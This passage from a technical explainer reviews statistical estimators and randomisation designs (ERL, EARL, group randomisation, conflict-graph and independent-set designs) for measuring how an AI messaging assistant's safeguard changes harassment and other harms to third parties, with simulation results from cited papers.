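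Unequal weights don't offer this protection unless they match users' true contributions. Suppose one user sent 30 of a recipient's 40 past messages and another sent 10, so the analyst sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25. If treating each user would prevent two abusive messages, the true effect of treating both is −4, but the weighted ERL estimate averages −3.2.

### How quickly the error shrinks

Harshaw and colleagues prove that, if harm has an upper limit and the provider assigns users independently, the mean squared error of ERL is at most a constant times

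r_max × d_max³ / n,

where r_max is the largest reach and d_max the highest degree. Raising the highest degree from 3 to 10 makes this bound 37 times as large. The corresponding bound for inverse-probability weighting grew almost 500-fold. The highest degree can also rise as the trial grows, provided that r_max × d_max³ grows more slowly than n. There is a limit, since no estimator is consistent when every user is linked to every third party.

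The condition for a normal distribution is much stricter: r_max⁴ × d_max¹⁰ must grow more slowly than n. With a reach of 20 and a degree of 3, that product is about 9.4 billion. Harshaw and colleagues conjecture that their condition is stronger than necessary. They also show that the exponent on d_max falls from 10 to 4 if the variance of every person's exposure stays above some fixed level.

### Estimating the variance without a bound

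If each person's harm changes linearly with exposure, the analyst can usually estimate the hidden products of harms that would otherwise require an upper bound. The variance of one person's term in the ERL estimate is the average of the term's square, minus β_i². The analyst can estimate the average square directly, but estimating β_i² is harder because there is only one observation from which to learn about that person's slope.

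The square of the outcome provides it:

Y_i² = α_i² + 2α_iβ_i x_i + β_i² x_i²

The coefficient on x_i² is β_i², so the analyst needs a weight that isolates the x_i² term and makes the others average zero. For a person with two linked users and a fair coin, the weight is +8 if both users share a treatment and −8 if they don't. If that person would get 6, 4 or 2 messages with zero, one or two treated users, the average is

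(8 × 36)/4 − (8 × 16)/2 + (8 × 4)/4 = 72 − 64 + 8 = 16,

which is the square of the true slope, −4.

The analyst can separate x_i² from x_i only if a person's exposure can take at least three values. A person with one linked user has an exposure of 0 or 1, and both numbers equal their own squares. For pairs of people, the analogous step isolates the product of their exposures. It fails if two people hear from exactly the same users with the same weights, because their exposures are then always equal.

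In these cases Harshaw and colleagues replace the missing terms with upper bounds, which makes the variance estimate too large on average. This excess disappears in large trials only if the number of affected pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, becomes negligible relative to n. Many recipients of abusive messages probably hear from just one user, so a provider's intervals will probably be somewhat conservative even in large trials. The variance estimate can also be negative, in which case Harshaw and colleagues suggest taking its absolute value or using a more conservative estimate.

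### The test on Amazon reviews

To test the method, Harshaw and colleagues simulated outcomes on their graph of Amazon reviews. After they removed less active customers and grouped the rest, the graph had about 1,000 outcome units, 2.4 million treatment units and 7.1 million links. This is far denser than their theory appears to allow. They drew 15,000 assignments for each of three scenarios. With a separate coin flip for each treatment unit, the results were:

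| Scenario | True effect | Typical error | Average width of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive slopes | About 2 | 0.66 | 2.6 | 95.1% |
| Slopes near zero | About 0 | 43.8 | 191 | 95.1% |
| Curved response | 0 | 24.4 | 95 | 95.1% |

The intervals contained the true effect as often as they should, but in two scenarios they were far too wide to be useful. In the second scenario, the error was 44 for satisfaction scores that averaged about 2. The errors arise because each outcome unit has so many links that independent coin flips leave exposures close to one half. The variance of exposure is then tiny, and dividing by it produces large weights.

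ERL did much better in the first scenario, mainly because outcomes there averaged about zero at an exposure of one half. ERL multiplies each raw outcome by a weight, so a high general level of harm adds noise even if the safeguard has no effect on it. An analyst can reduce this noise by first subtracting a fixed baseline from every outcome, which doesn't change the average estimate because the weights average zero. The subtraction makes little difference for rare harms, whose average is already near zero. Assigning treatment units in groups also reduced the error by more than 85% in all three scenarios.

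### Thresholds, saturation and pile-ons

Harm from harassment may not be proportional to exposure. One credible threat can be enough to make someone move house, and a second may add little. In a pile-on, by contrast, each message may be tolerable alone, and the harm comes from many people writing at once.

Harshaw and colleagues show that when the response is curved, ERL fits a straight line to each person's response and estimates the average slope of those lines. The fit gives most weight to the exposures that occur most often. With ten linked users and a fair coin, 89% of assignments produce an exposure between 0.3 and 0.7, so the fitted line describes the middle of the curve, while the deployment-wide effect depends only on the responses at exposures of 0 and 1.

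The table shows the average ERL estimate for two simple patterns of harm. In both, a person is harmed under no deployment but not under full deployment, so the true effect is −1. In the threshold pattern, one untreated user is enough to cause the harm. In the pile-on pattern, the harm occurs only if more than half of the person's users are untreated.

| Degree | True effect | ERL with a threshold | ERL with a pile-on |
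|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.31 | −1.88 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.02 | −2.46 |

For people with ten users and a threshold, ERL's estimate is only 2% of the true effect. A provider would conclude that the safeguard is nearly useless, even though switching it on for every user would protect all of these people. In the pile-on, ERL estimates that the probability of harm falls by 2.46, which is impossible and might alert the analyst. But if the harm affected one person in 10,000, the same exaggeration would give a plausible number.

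Saturation at a higher level causes a similar error. If a recipient's distress rises with each of the first two untreated senders but no further, the true effect is −2, but with ten users the ERL estimate averages about −0.2.

Gentler curves cause less bias. Suppose harm rises with the square of the number of untreated senders, perhaps because each pair of senders encourages each other. With equal link weights and a fair coin, ERL is still unbiased, because exposures are symmetric around one half and the curvature has no net effect on the fitted slope. The same is true of any harm that depends on users singly and in pairs, but not in larger groups. This also explains why the Amazon estimates in the curved scenario were centred on the true effect, even though the response was strongly curved.

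This symmetry doesn't hold in small trials. If the provider treats 10% of users and each recipient has ten senders, ERL overstates the effect under the squared pattern by 72%, because most exposures are close to zero, where protecting one more sender makes the largest difference.

A provider can partly check for curvature. The coin flips randomly divide recipients with three users into groups with zero, one, two and three treated users. If harm changes in proportion to exposure, the average harm in the four groups should fall roughly on a line. The check is much weaker for recipients with ten users, because hardly any of them have none or all of their users treated, and those are the cases where a wrong assumption distorts the estimate most.

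### Models that allow some curvature

*Exploiting Neighborhood Interference with Low Order Interactions under Unit Randomized Design* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) offers a range of assumptions between additive harm and no assumption at all. The analyst chooses a number k and assumes that the treatments of at most k users can combine to produce an additional effect. Harm is additive if k is 1, and can follow any pattern if k equals a person's degree. For example, if a recipient's relatives influence one another's messages, and the recipient's colleagues influence one another's, but neither group influences the other, then k is the size of the larger group.

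For small treatment probabilities p, the variance bound of the estimator from Cortez and colleagues is proportional to d^(2k+2)/(n p^k), where d is the degree. The corresponding bound for inverse-probability weighting is d²/(n p^d). If the provider treats 1% of users, each increase of k by one multiplies 1/p^k by 100. Cortez and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable when p is small and k is much smaller than d. They also note that threshold and saturation models generally need k to equal d, so their estimator helps little with the harms that are most problematic for ERL.

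Doudchenko and colleagues estimate a curve for the population instead of a line for each person. They use the generalised propensity score, the chance that someone with a given set of links would have a particular exposure. The analyst models harm as a function of exposure and this score, predicts everyone's harm at exposures of 1 and 0, and averages the difference. People with many links rarely reach extreme exposures, and the score corrects for this. The curve can bend, but when few people have exposures near 0 or 1, the predictions there depend on the shape chosen for the model.

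### When only some users take part

Deleting unenrolled users from the graph also biases ERL. Kurennoy shows that, under additive harm, ERL on the reduced graph estimates q·τ on average, where q is the enrolment rate and τ is the true effect. A trial that enrols 10% of users would therefore show, on average, a tenth of the effect.

Suppose ten users each send the same recipient two abusive messages a month without the safeguard and none with it. Full deployment would then reduce the abuse by 20 messages a month. If only one of the ten takes part in the experiment and gets the safeguard, the recipient gets 2 fewer messages a month, and the analyst mistakes that reduction for the effect of full deployment.

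The mistake is especially dangerous when an intervention increases harm. If a more permissive assistant would add five abusive messages per recipient under full deployment, the trial's estimate would be an increase of only half a message. The confidence interval would be narrow but centred on the wrong number, so the provider could not detect the error from the data.

Kurennoy's correction is called EARL, for exposure- and allocation-reweighted linear estimator. It divides each enrolled link's contribution by the enrolment rate:

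τ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i Y_i Σ_j S_j (z_j − p) / (q p(1 − p)),

where the inner sum runs over the users linked to person i, and S_j is 1 if user j is enrolled and 0 otherwise. This is the estimate from the reduced graph divided by q. Kurennoy proves that no other estimator in a natural class, which reweights links by enrolment status and remains unbiased, has a smaller variance.

EARL requires the provider to choose enrolled users at random and to assign treatment independently of enrolment. A third party's expected harm must be the sum of separate contributions from only the users linked to them. Each user can contribute one amount if treated, another if enrolled but untreated, and a third if not enrolled. Users who are not enrolled can therefore take part in other experiments, as long as each user is in only one.

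If harm isn't additive, low enrolment makes the error worse. For example, a recipient might have three senders, any one of whom is enough to cause harm. ERL captures 75% of the effect when all users are enrolled and assigned by a fair coin, but EARL captures 3% when 20% are enrolled and everyone else uses the current assistant.

Kurennoy tested EARL in simulations with a true effect of about 2. This table gives the typical error of EARL, followed by that of deleting unenrolled users:

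| Graph | 20% enrolled | 50% enrolled | 80% enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, degrees 1 to 10 | 0.53 / 1.59 | 0.32 / 1.01 | 0.23 / 0.45 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.28 / 1.61 | 0.19 / 1.01 | 0.16 / 0.42 |
| Film ratings | 1.44 / 1.66 | 1.07 / 1.15 | 0.89 / 0.82 |

EARL was up to six times as accurate as deletion, but only slightly more accurate on the dense graph of film ratings. This scenario somewhat favoured EARL, because unenrolled users were in another experiment that happened to raise outcomes by about as much as the baseline was below zero, which kept the overall level of outcomes small. When unenrolled users had the control version instead, deletion gave lower error on the film graph at every enrolment rate, and on the artificial graph at rates of 20% or less. On the Amazon graph, EARL was still up to five times as accurate.

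Deletion can have lower error because multiplying an estimate by q shrinks its noise as well as its average. It also did better when the true effect was close to zero, because there was little to understate. This is a weak reason to prefer deletion, because at 20% enrolment it has lower error only if EARL's standard error is more than 82% of the true effect, and a trial that imprecise would detect the effect less than a quarter of the time. The two estimates also give the same significance test, since one is a fixed multiple of the other, so deletion is no better at detecting harm and it understates the harm's size.

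Kurennoy gives two ways to estimate EARL's variance. The first is a formula that is exactly unbiased if all users linked to a person contribute equally. The second redraws enrolment and treatment many times while keeping the observed outcomes fixed. It is valid only under the hypothesis that neither treatment nor enrolment affects expected harm, which is false if unenrolled users are in another experiment whose intervention works. In simulations where this hypothesis was false, the estimated variance was up to 17% too high, but Kurennoy cautions that it could be too low in other settings. Kurennoy also notes a flaw in Shi and colleagues' proof for the same procedure when all users are enrolled, and lists their preprint as withdrawn.

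### When only some users are eligible

The provider can treat enrolled users as representative of everyone if they were enrolled at random, but not if a safeguard works only in English, say, or only in the latest version of an app. *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (Tan, Bayati and colleagues, 2025) covers trials in which eligibility is a fixed characteristic and ineligible users never receive the treatment. Dividing by the share of eligible users would be wrong here, because ineligible users may behave differently.

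Treating every eligible user instead of none can change harm in two ways. The primary total treatment effect is the change that comes through eligible users, averaged over third parties linked to at least one of them. The secondary total treatment effect is the change that comes through ineligible users, averaged over third parties linked to both kinds of user. The secondary effect would capture displacement, as when a blocked user asks a friend with an older version of the app to send the message.

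Tan and colleagues estimate these effects by fitting machine-learning models that predict outcomes from exposure, the number of links and the generalised propensity score, then comparing predictions under full and zero exposure. They resample the treatment units to obtain confidence intervals.

They also show how to calculate effects from the user side. Suppose treating all 10,000 eligible users would make each send six fewer abusive messages on average, and these users are linked to 30,000 recipients. The total would fall by 60,000, so each recipient would get two fewer abusive messages from eligible users on average. This works for any outcome that is a sum over links, such as a count of messages, even if users influence one another's behaviour, but not for the share of recipients who received at least one threat. Working from the user side was about 1,000 times faster in a system with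 300 treatment units and 300,000 outcome units.

In their simulations, a comparison that ignored interference underestimated the primary effect by 15% to 20%, while a flexible regression was within 0.5% of the truth. A quadratic model was accurate when outcome units had about three eligible links on average, but with eight links and 40% of eligible units treated, it estimated 0.58 when the true value was 1.46. A model that is accurate on one graph can therefore be badly wrong on a denser one, where it has to extrapolate further.

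Tan and colleagues, who all list Amazon as an affiliation, then analysed two real experiments with about 7,000 and 8,000 eligible units. They don't identify the metrics, though the third was the main one for deciding whether to launch. They also don't report the size of any effect.

| Experiment | Metric | Ignoring interference | Tan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Positive, significant | Negative, not significant |
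| A | 2 | Positive, not significant | Negative, not significant |
| A | 3 | Negative, not significant | Positive, significant |
| B | 1 | Positive, not significant | Negative, not significant |
| B | 2 | Positive, significant | Positive, not significant |
| B | 3 | Positive, not significant | Negative, not significant |

Before the analysis, Tan and colleagues expected on economic grounds that ignoring interference would make the first metric look too high. The new method gave a lower estimate for that metric in both experiments. In experiment A, it also changed the result on the launch metric from an insignificant fall to a significant rise. This reversal shows that the choice of method can change a launch decision. It does not show which result was right, because they had no prior expectation about the direction of bias for the launch metric and nobody observed full deployment.

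## Randomising users in groups

A provider that doubts ERL's assumption that harm changes in proportion to exposure can instead randomise users in groups, giving everyone in a group the same treatment. This makes it more likely that all the users connected to a third party share one treatment.

Suppose a recipient hears from ten users, five at each of two companies. If a separate fair coin decides whether each user gets the safeguard, the chance that all ten have it is 1 in 1,024. With one coin for each company, the chance is 1 in 4. In general it is p^k, where p is the probability that a group is treated and k is the number of groups the recipient hears from. In a trial that treats 1% of users, a recipient who hears from three users in the same group has a 1 in 100 chance of full treatment, compared with 1 in a million if each user is randomised separately.

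The analyst can treat each group as a single user. A third party's degree is then the number of groups linked to them, and a group's reach is the number of people its members can affect. With these changes, the earlier estimators, variance formulas and conditions on the graph still apply.

Grouping also makes ERL less sensitive to its assumption, because exposures move towards 0 and 1, the only values that matter for τ. Take a recipient with ten senders, any one of whom is enough to cause harm. ERL captures 2% of the effect if each sender is randomised with a separate fair coin, all of it if the senders form two groups of five, and 61% if they form a group of nine and a group of one.

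### What grouping costs

The drawback of grouping users is fewer independent random assignments. If the provider put all its users in one group, everyone would have an exposure of exactly 0 or 1, but the provider would observe either full deployment or no deployment, with nothing to compare it to.

With many groups, the cost depends on how much harm differs between them. Suppose the groups are towns of equal size, each recipient hears only from users in one town, and the safeguard has no effect. With a fair coin, the standard error is about

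2 × (standard deviation of the towns' average harm) / √(number of towns).

The table applies this to a million recipients, each linked to ten users. The number of abusive messages a recipient gets per month has a standard deviation of 5. The grouped trials have 1,000 towns. The rows for separate flips ignore the extra variance from users linked to more than one recipient, so they make that design look somewhat better than it would be.

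| Randomisation | Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each user separately | Inverse-probability weighting | 0.23 |
| Each user separately | ERL, after subtracting the average | 0.03 |
| Towns whose averages have a standard deviation of 1 | Either | 0.06 |
| Towns whose averages have a standard deviation of 4 | Either | 0.25 |

Grouping makes inverse-probability weighting almost four times as precise if towns are fairly similar, but slightly less precise if they differ a lot. ERL with separate flips has the smallest standard error, but it is the only method in the table that depends on a model of harm.

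### Finding groups in the graph

Users can be randomised in existing groups, such as towns or companies, or in groups that an algorithm finds from the links. *Variance Reduction in Bipartite Experiments through Correlation Clustering* (Pouget-Abadie, Aydin and colleagues, 2019) presents such an algorithm for bipartite experiments. It takes the graph with its link weights and aims to maximise the variance of exposure across third parties, averaged over the possible assignments. A single group containing every user scores zero, because all third parties would then have the same exposure.

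The algorithm first replaces the bipartite graph with a graph of users only, in which users j and k have a link with weight

W_jk = Σ_i w_ij w_ik − (1/n)(Σ_i w_ij)(Σ_i w_ik),

where w_ij is user j's weight in third party i's exposure. The first term is large if j and k affect the same people. The second is the overlap one would expect from their total weights alone. The remaining task is known as correlation clustering: keep pairs with positive weights together and pairs with negative weights apart, as far as possible. No known fast method solves this exactly, so the algorithm starts with each user alone and then moves users or merges groups whenever that improves the objective. The output is a list of groups, and the analyst doesn't have to choose how many there are.

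In the earlier example with four users, A hears from user 1, B from users 1 and 2, C from users 2 and 3, and D from user 4. With equal link weights, W is positive only for users 2 and 3. It is negative for users 1 and 2, even though both write to B, because user 1 already has a large total weight as A's only sender. The best grouping therefore joins users 2 and 3 and leaves the others alone. This turns out to be a good choice for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

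| Groups | Variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate |
|---|---|
| Each user alone | 52.75 |
| Users 2 and 3 together | 42.75 |
| Users 1, 2 and 3 together | 46.1 |
| All four together | 56.25 |

Pouget-Abadie and colleagues tested the algorithm on the graph of Amazon reviews, with 2.4 million items to randomise and 34,000 customers to measure, and it produced 86 groups. With a random tenth of the groups treated, the standard deviation of exposure was almost 70% of the largest possible value, higher than with any other grouping they tried. When they simulated outcomes that grew with the square root of exposure and fitted a straight line to them, the algorithm's groups gave clearly lower error than the alternatives unless the outcomes were very noisy. A tenth of 86 is only about nine groups, so the result of a real trial of this kind would depend heavily on which nine were drawn.

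Their justification for the objective assumes that different people's errors are independent. Harshaw and colleagues object that it ignores correlation between exposures, and propose an alternative called Exposure-Design. It takes the same input and also outputs groups, but maximises

Σ_i [Var(x_i) − φ Σ_{j≠i} Cov(x_i, x_j)].

The first term favours exposures that vary widely, because ERL divides by that variance. The second penalises pairs of people whose exposures rise and fall together, and φ sets the size of the penalty. Correlation clustering is the special case φ = 1/(n − 1), so its penalty is very small in a large trial. In the four-user example, a φ below 1/8 groups users 1, 2 and 3 together, a φ between 1/8 and 1 groups only users 2 and 3, and a larger φ puts each user in a separate group.

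The search again starts with each user alone and moves one user at a time. Harshaw and colleagues also cap the share of all links that any group can have, so that no single coin flip affects too many people. They compared the designs in their three Amazon scenarios, using ERL each time. The table gives the typical error:

| Scenario | Separate flips | Correlation clustering | Exposure-Design, φ = 0.223 | Exposure-Design, φ = 1 | Balanced partition |
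|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive slopes | 0.66 | 0.087 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.072 |
| Slopes near zero | 43.8 | 2.05 | 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.86 |
| Curved response | 24.4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.78 |

The balanced partition divides the graph into groups of similar size while cutting few links. Which grouping was used mattered much less than whether users were grouped at all. Exposure-Design did best in the two linear scenarios, but only with the value of φ that had the lowest error in these same simulations, which a real experimenter couldn't know. With φ = 1, it did worse than the balanced partition in two of the three scenarios. Harshaw and colleagues recommend choosing φ by simulation, or using about 1/4 if that isn't possible.

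Even when users were grouped, the 95% intervals in the scenario with slopes near zero were at least 7 points wide, more than three times the average satisfaction score. In the first scenario, intervals under Exposure-Design contained the true effect only 91.5% of the time.

### When links cross between groups

Another approach is to accept some bias and choose groups that minimise it. *Cluster Randomized Designs for One-Sided Bipartite Experiments* (Brennan, Mirrokni and Pouget-Abadie, 2022) does this for a different kind of bipartite experiment, in which the people who get the treatment are also the people whose outcomes are measured. In its example, customers compete for holiday rentals. The influence passes through two links, from one customer to a rental and from that rental to another customer who wants it.

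The algorithm takes the graph of customers and rentals and the number of groups. It calculates how strongly each customer influences each other customer, then splits the customers into equal groups so that as little influence as possible crosses between groups. The analyst compares the average outcomes of treated and untreated customers without weighting. Brennan and colleagues prove that this grouping minimises the worst-case bias of that comparison if outcomes are linear and the interference has a limited size. They prefer the unweighted comparison because inverse-probability weighting would be too variable on graphs this dense.

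The method leaves the number of groups to the analyst. The analyst can use data from before the experiment to estimate how the variance depends on the number of groups, but not how the bias depends on it, because nobody in that data had the treatment.

They tested the method on simulated graphs with 1,000 customers, 2,000 rentals and 20 underlying communities. Each customer had a 50% chance of a link to each rental in their own community, and the chance of a link to rentals outside it varied. The second column below follows from those chances, and the third compares the reported bias with the bias from randomising each customer separately.

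| Chance of a link to another community | Share of links that cross communities | Bias remaining after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 0.5% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 100% |

Even a small share of links crossing between communities lets considerable influence escape. If 16% of links cross, influence that travels over two links stays inside a community only if neither link crosses, which has a probability of about 0.84², or 71%.

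Third parties are easier in this respect, because a user affects a recipient through one link. Suppose a provider assigns each recipient to the group with the most of their senders, then compares recipients in treated and untreated groups. If harm is additive, senders contribute equally, and 16% of each recipient's senders belong to other groups, the comparison recovers 84% of τ on average. If two-thirds belong to other groups, it recovers a third.

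### Designs built around the outcomes that τ needs

A provider can start with the outcomes that enter τ, rather than with groups, and look for a randomisation under which those outcomes are often observed. The main results for this approach concern networks where the people treated are also the people whose outcomes are measured. The designs extend naturally to third parties who are separate from the users, but the published proofs don't directly cover that case.

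Kandiros, Pipis and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict Graph Design*, link two people if no assignment could reveal every combination of the outcomes that the effect compares. For τ, two recipients conflict if they share a user, because that user can't both have the safeguard for one recipient and lack it for the other. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the conflict graph, a measure of its overall connectedness that lies between its average and maximum degree. (Each person counts as conflicting with themselves.) For recipients, the design would work like this:

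1. Each recipient independently draws a request: "treat all my users" or "treat none", each with probability 1/(4λ), and otherwise no request.
2. The provider ranks recipients so that nobody conflicts with more than λ − 1 people ranked above them. Such a ranking always exists.
3. It grants a request only if no higher-ranked recipient in conflict with that person has also made one. Users whom no granted request covers go without the safeguard.

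The estimator weights each recipient with a granted request by the inverse of its probability, which has an exact formula. It ignores recipients whose users all happen to share a treatment by accident. This seems wasteful, but Kandiros and colleagues show that including them would lose the guarantee on the error. The variance is at most

12.5 × λ/n × (mean squared outcome under full deployment + mean squared outcome under none).

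The table compares this with a similar bound for separate fair coin flips. The comparison assumes that the result carries over to bipartite graphs, that each user reaches 20 recipients, and that no two recipients share more than one user. Both bounds are multiples of the mean squared outcomes divided by n.

| Degree | λ | Separate flips | Conflict graph design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 128 | 725 |
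| 10 | 191 | 2,426 | 2,388 |
| 15 | 286 | 66,104 | 3,575 |

The design discards too many recipients to be worthwhile at low degrees, but it has a large advantage at high degrees. This is because λ grows roughly in proportion to the degree, while the weights double with each extra user when each user is randomised separately.

Independent-set designs use a simpler rule to similar effect. In Karwa and colleagues' version for τ, adapted to recipients, each recipient draws a random number and becomes focal if it is lower than the number of every other recipient they share a user with. Focal recipients have no users in common, so the provider can flip a separate coin for each one and treat all or none of that recipient's users. A recipient who has ten users, and shares at least one of them with each of 190 other recipients, has a 1 in 191 chance of being focal and so a 1 in 382 chance of having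 all ten treated.

Karwa and colleagues prove that the variance of such designs grows only polynomially with degree on every graph. Under group randomisation, the variance can grow exponentially in the worst case, because grouping helps only if a person's links fall in few groups. If the ten users belong to two groups, the chance of full treatment is 1 in 4, far higher than 1 in 382. If they belong to ten groups, it is again 1 in 1,024. Karwa and colleagues say their framework can represent bipartite interference, but they develop these designs for a single kind of unit.

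*Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) describes a compromise in which each group is made up of one focal person and some of their neighbours, who all get the focal person's treatment. LinkedIn has used such groups. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), a later version of LinkedIn's method produced a sample five times as large without making the groups worse.

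*A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (Kandiros, Harshaw and Sävje, 2026) studies the smallest worst-case error that any combination of design and estimator can achieve on a given network. If everyone conflicts with d others, the best mean squared error for τ lies between √d/n and d/n, apart from constant factors. With 100 conflicts per person, these limits differ by a factor of ten, so a design that needs only a tenth as many people might exist. Kandiros, Harshaw and Sävje conjecture that closing the gap is computationally hard in general.

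With their upper limit, the analyst can also leave out a few people and accept the resulting bias. Suppose every user writes to one government minister, and each of a million other recipients hears from a different single user. The minister then conflicts with every other recipient, which raises λ to about 1,000. Leaving the minister out reduces the corresponding term in the limit to about 3, including the penalty for the bias. A provider therefore has good reason to estimate τ without the most prominent recipients and study them separately.

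Karwa and Airoldi prove that randomising ordinary groups and using the Horvitz–Thompson estimator attains the best possible rate for τ on networks with restricted growth, where the number of people within k steps of anyone doesn't grow too quickly with k. Networks based on physical distance tend to have this property. Their bipartite results concern the effect of small changes in exposure, such as having four treated users instead of three, not that of full deployment.

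### Workplaces, schools and towns

The provider of a messaging assistant could randomise whole workplaces, schools or towns. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* states the usual condition for this to work, which is that there are many links within groups and few between them.

Schools are probably suitable groups for studying bullying, since pupils mostly target people they know. Workplaces should be suitable for studying harassment by colleagues, and a provider that sells the assistant to companies already knows which users work together. For peer review, the groups could be research fields, because most of a paper's reviewers come from the same field. Randomising groups also helps when the safeguard blocks a pupil who then asks a classmate to write the message, because the classmate's assistant has the safeguard too.

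Grouping users by town is less reliable. If a local councillor has eight senders in town and two in different towns elsewhere, the senders fall into three groups, so the chance that all ten are treated is still 1 in 8. But if a video of the councillor spreads online and ten strangers in ten towns start sending threats, the chance is 1 in 1,024, the same as if each sender were randomised separately. Grouping then leaves the provider with fewer coin flips overall without making full treatment of the councillor's senders any more likely. The same problem arises with scams, unsolicited job applications and pile-ons against public figures, because the people involved usually have no prior connection.

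Large groups are a problem even when few links cross between groups. A city whose users reach a tenth of all recipients affects the estimate in the same way as a single account with that reach. The provider could split the city into districts, but more links would then cross between groups.

A provider can check most of this before the trial. It can use last quarter's messages to count how many groups each recipient heard from and how many recipients each group reached. It can also simulate randomly assigning the groups, run the planned analysis on the old outcomes, and repeat this many times to see how much the estimate varies when there is no effect. If most recipients hear from one or two groups and the estimates vary little, group randomisation is a good choice.

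If a minority of recipients hear from users in many groups, the provider can exclude those recipients before the trial. The result would describe bullying among classmates or colleagues fairly well, but would leave out people targeted by large numbers of strangers.

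## When each third party is linked to many users

Randomising users in groups works when the users linked to each third party fall into a few groups. Some harms come from so many unconnected users that no grouping can meet this condition. A job applicant who writes their own letters may compete with hundreds of users whose assistants write theirs. A small website's place in search results may depend on thousands of users who publish generated pages. People may ignore a charity's emails because so many scammers now write convincing ones. In all three cases the graph is dense, and hardly any third party is linked only to users with the same treatment.

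Suppose a provider measures a million third parties and flips a separate fair coin to decide whether each user is treated. If every third party has ten linked users, about 977 of them have only treated users and another 977 have only untreated ones. With 20 linked users, there is about one of each. Even 977 people are too few to estimate the rate of a rare harm. If the harm affects one person in 10,000, the analyst would expect about 0.1 victims among them.

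Treating more than half the users makes full treatment more common but makes its opposite vanish:

| Degree | Only treated users, 50% treated | Only treated users, 90% treated | Only untreated users, 90% treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 977 | 348,678 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 1 | 121,577 | Almost 0 |
| 50 | Almost 0 | 5,154 | Almost 0 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 27 | Almost 0 |

### When everyone is linked to every user

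In the limiting case, every third party is linked to every user, so all third parties have the same exposure. The provider then observes harm at only one level of exposure, however many people it measures. This is why, as Harshaw and colleagues note, no estimator is consistent on such a graph. A search engine that shows everyone the same results comes close to this case.

An argument that Karwa and Airoldi use for their lower bounds gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose each third party either suffers harm or doesn't, and the provider flips one coin to treat either all users or none. Imagine two worlds in which nobody suffers harm without deployment. Full deployment harms nobody in the first world, so τ is 0, and everybody in the second, so τ is 1. If the coin leaves all users untreated, the provider sees the same data in both worlds. The safest estimate is one half, which is wrong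 by one half in either world. The coin leaves all users untreated in half of all trials, so in at least one of the worlds the mean squared error is at least ½ × ¼ = 1/8, which means a typical error of at least 0.35. This minimum is the same however many third parties there are. Flipping a separate coin for each user is worse still, because it almost never treats all users or none.

Assuming that harm changes in proportion to exposure isn't enough to estimate the effect of full deployment. If half of all users have the safeguard and recipients get five abusive messages on average, going from no deployment to full deployment might reduce the average from six to four or raise it from four to six.

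Delarue and Lobel (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators under Interference*, for networks in which the people treated are also the people measured. They study estimators that weight each person's outcome only by that person's own treatment. In one of their examples, five people all affect one another, and outcomes range from −1 to 1. Treating everyone lowers each person's outcome from 1 to −1, yet whenever only some people are treated, they do better than the untreated by 0.5. Similarly, job applicants with an AI assistant may beat those without one even though all of them end up worse off.

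Delarue and Lobel prove that once a person's contacts can together matter as much as the person's own treatment, and a fair coin assigns treatment, the estimator of this kind with the best worst-case performance is always zero, whatever the data. They suggest treating everyone, measuring the result directly, and using other assumptions to bound what would have happened without treatment. For example, a provider might launch a safeguard and find 0.8 victims per 10,000 people. If older records suggest that the figure would otherwise have been between 0.9 and 1.2, τ lies between −0.4 and −0.1 per 10,000. This range doesn't use the randomisation, and its reliability depends on the older records.

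### All-or-none and policy-averaged effects

The deployment-wide effect compares two particular assignments. A provider could instead compare two policies, such as giving each user a 20% rather than a 10% chance of treatment. A policy-averaged effect is the difference in mean harm between two policies, averaged over the assignments each could produce. Karwa and colleagues call the first kind of effect an average causal effect and the second an expected causal effect.

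Third parties with mixed exposure contribute directly to an estimate of a policy-averaged effect. If someone is linked to ten users and the policy treats 20% of users, the most likely outcome is that two of the ten are treated, so the harm that person suffers with two treated users is part of what the provider wants to know. The same observation can be used to estimate τ only with a model that relates it to full deployment or no deployment.

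Karwa and colleagues compare the two kinds of effect under designs that ignore the graph, such as a separate coin flip for each user. For all-or-none effects, any unbiased estimator can need a sample that grows exponentially with degree. In their bound for fair coin flips, the highest degree can grow only about as fast as half the base-2 logarithm of n, which is about 10 for a million people. For policy-averaged effects, the required sample grows only polynomially if the trial assigns treatment in the same way as the policy. An example is the expected indirect effect, which adds up the effects of treating each linked user while the other users' treatments vary at random. For this effect, on networks where people share few contacts, the degree can grow at any rate slower than the fourth root of n, which is about 32 for a million people. These are growth rates with unspecified constants, so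 neither figure is an exact limit.

Karwa and colleagues found the same gap in simulations with 2,000 people who were both treated and measured. The error in estimating the effect of a person's own treatment rose exponentially with the average number of contacts when the effect was defined with all contacts untreated, but stayed flat when the effect was averaged over the contacts' random treatments.

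Designs that use the graph avoid the exponential penalty in estimating τ, but they still work poorly when the graph is very dense. The independent-set design, for instance, uses focal recipients who have no users in common. If each of a million recipients hears from 1,000 users chosen at random and each user reaches 1,000 recipients, a typical recipient shares a user with more than 600,000 others, so a trial would have only one or two focal recipients.

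Policy-averaged effects can also answer questions about people who were never randomised. *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* applies them to the anti-bullying experiment in US schools. In each treated school, about 50 students were eligible for the programme, of whom half were chosen, and about 200 were ineligible. The analysis estimates the effect of treating students and their close friends while the other students' treatments vary. It finds that this improved awareness of conflict, but finds no significant reduction in the number of conflicts.

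### The effect of one more treated user

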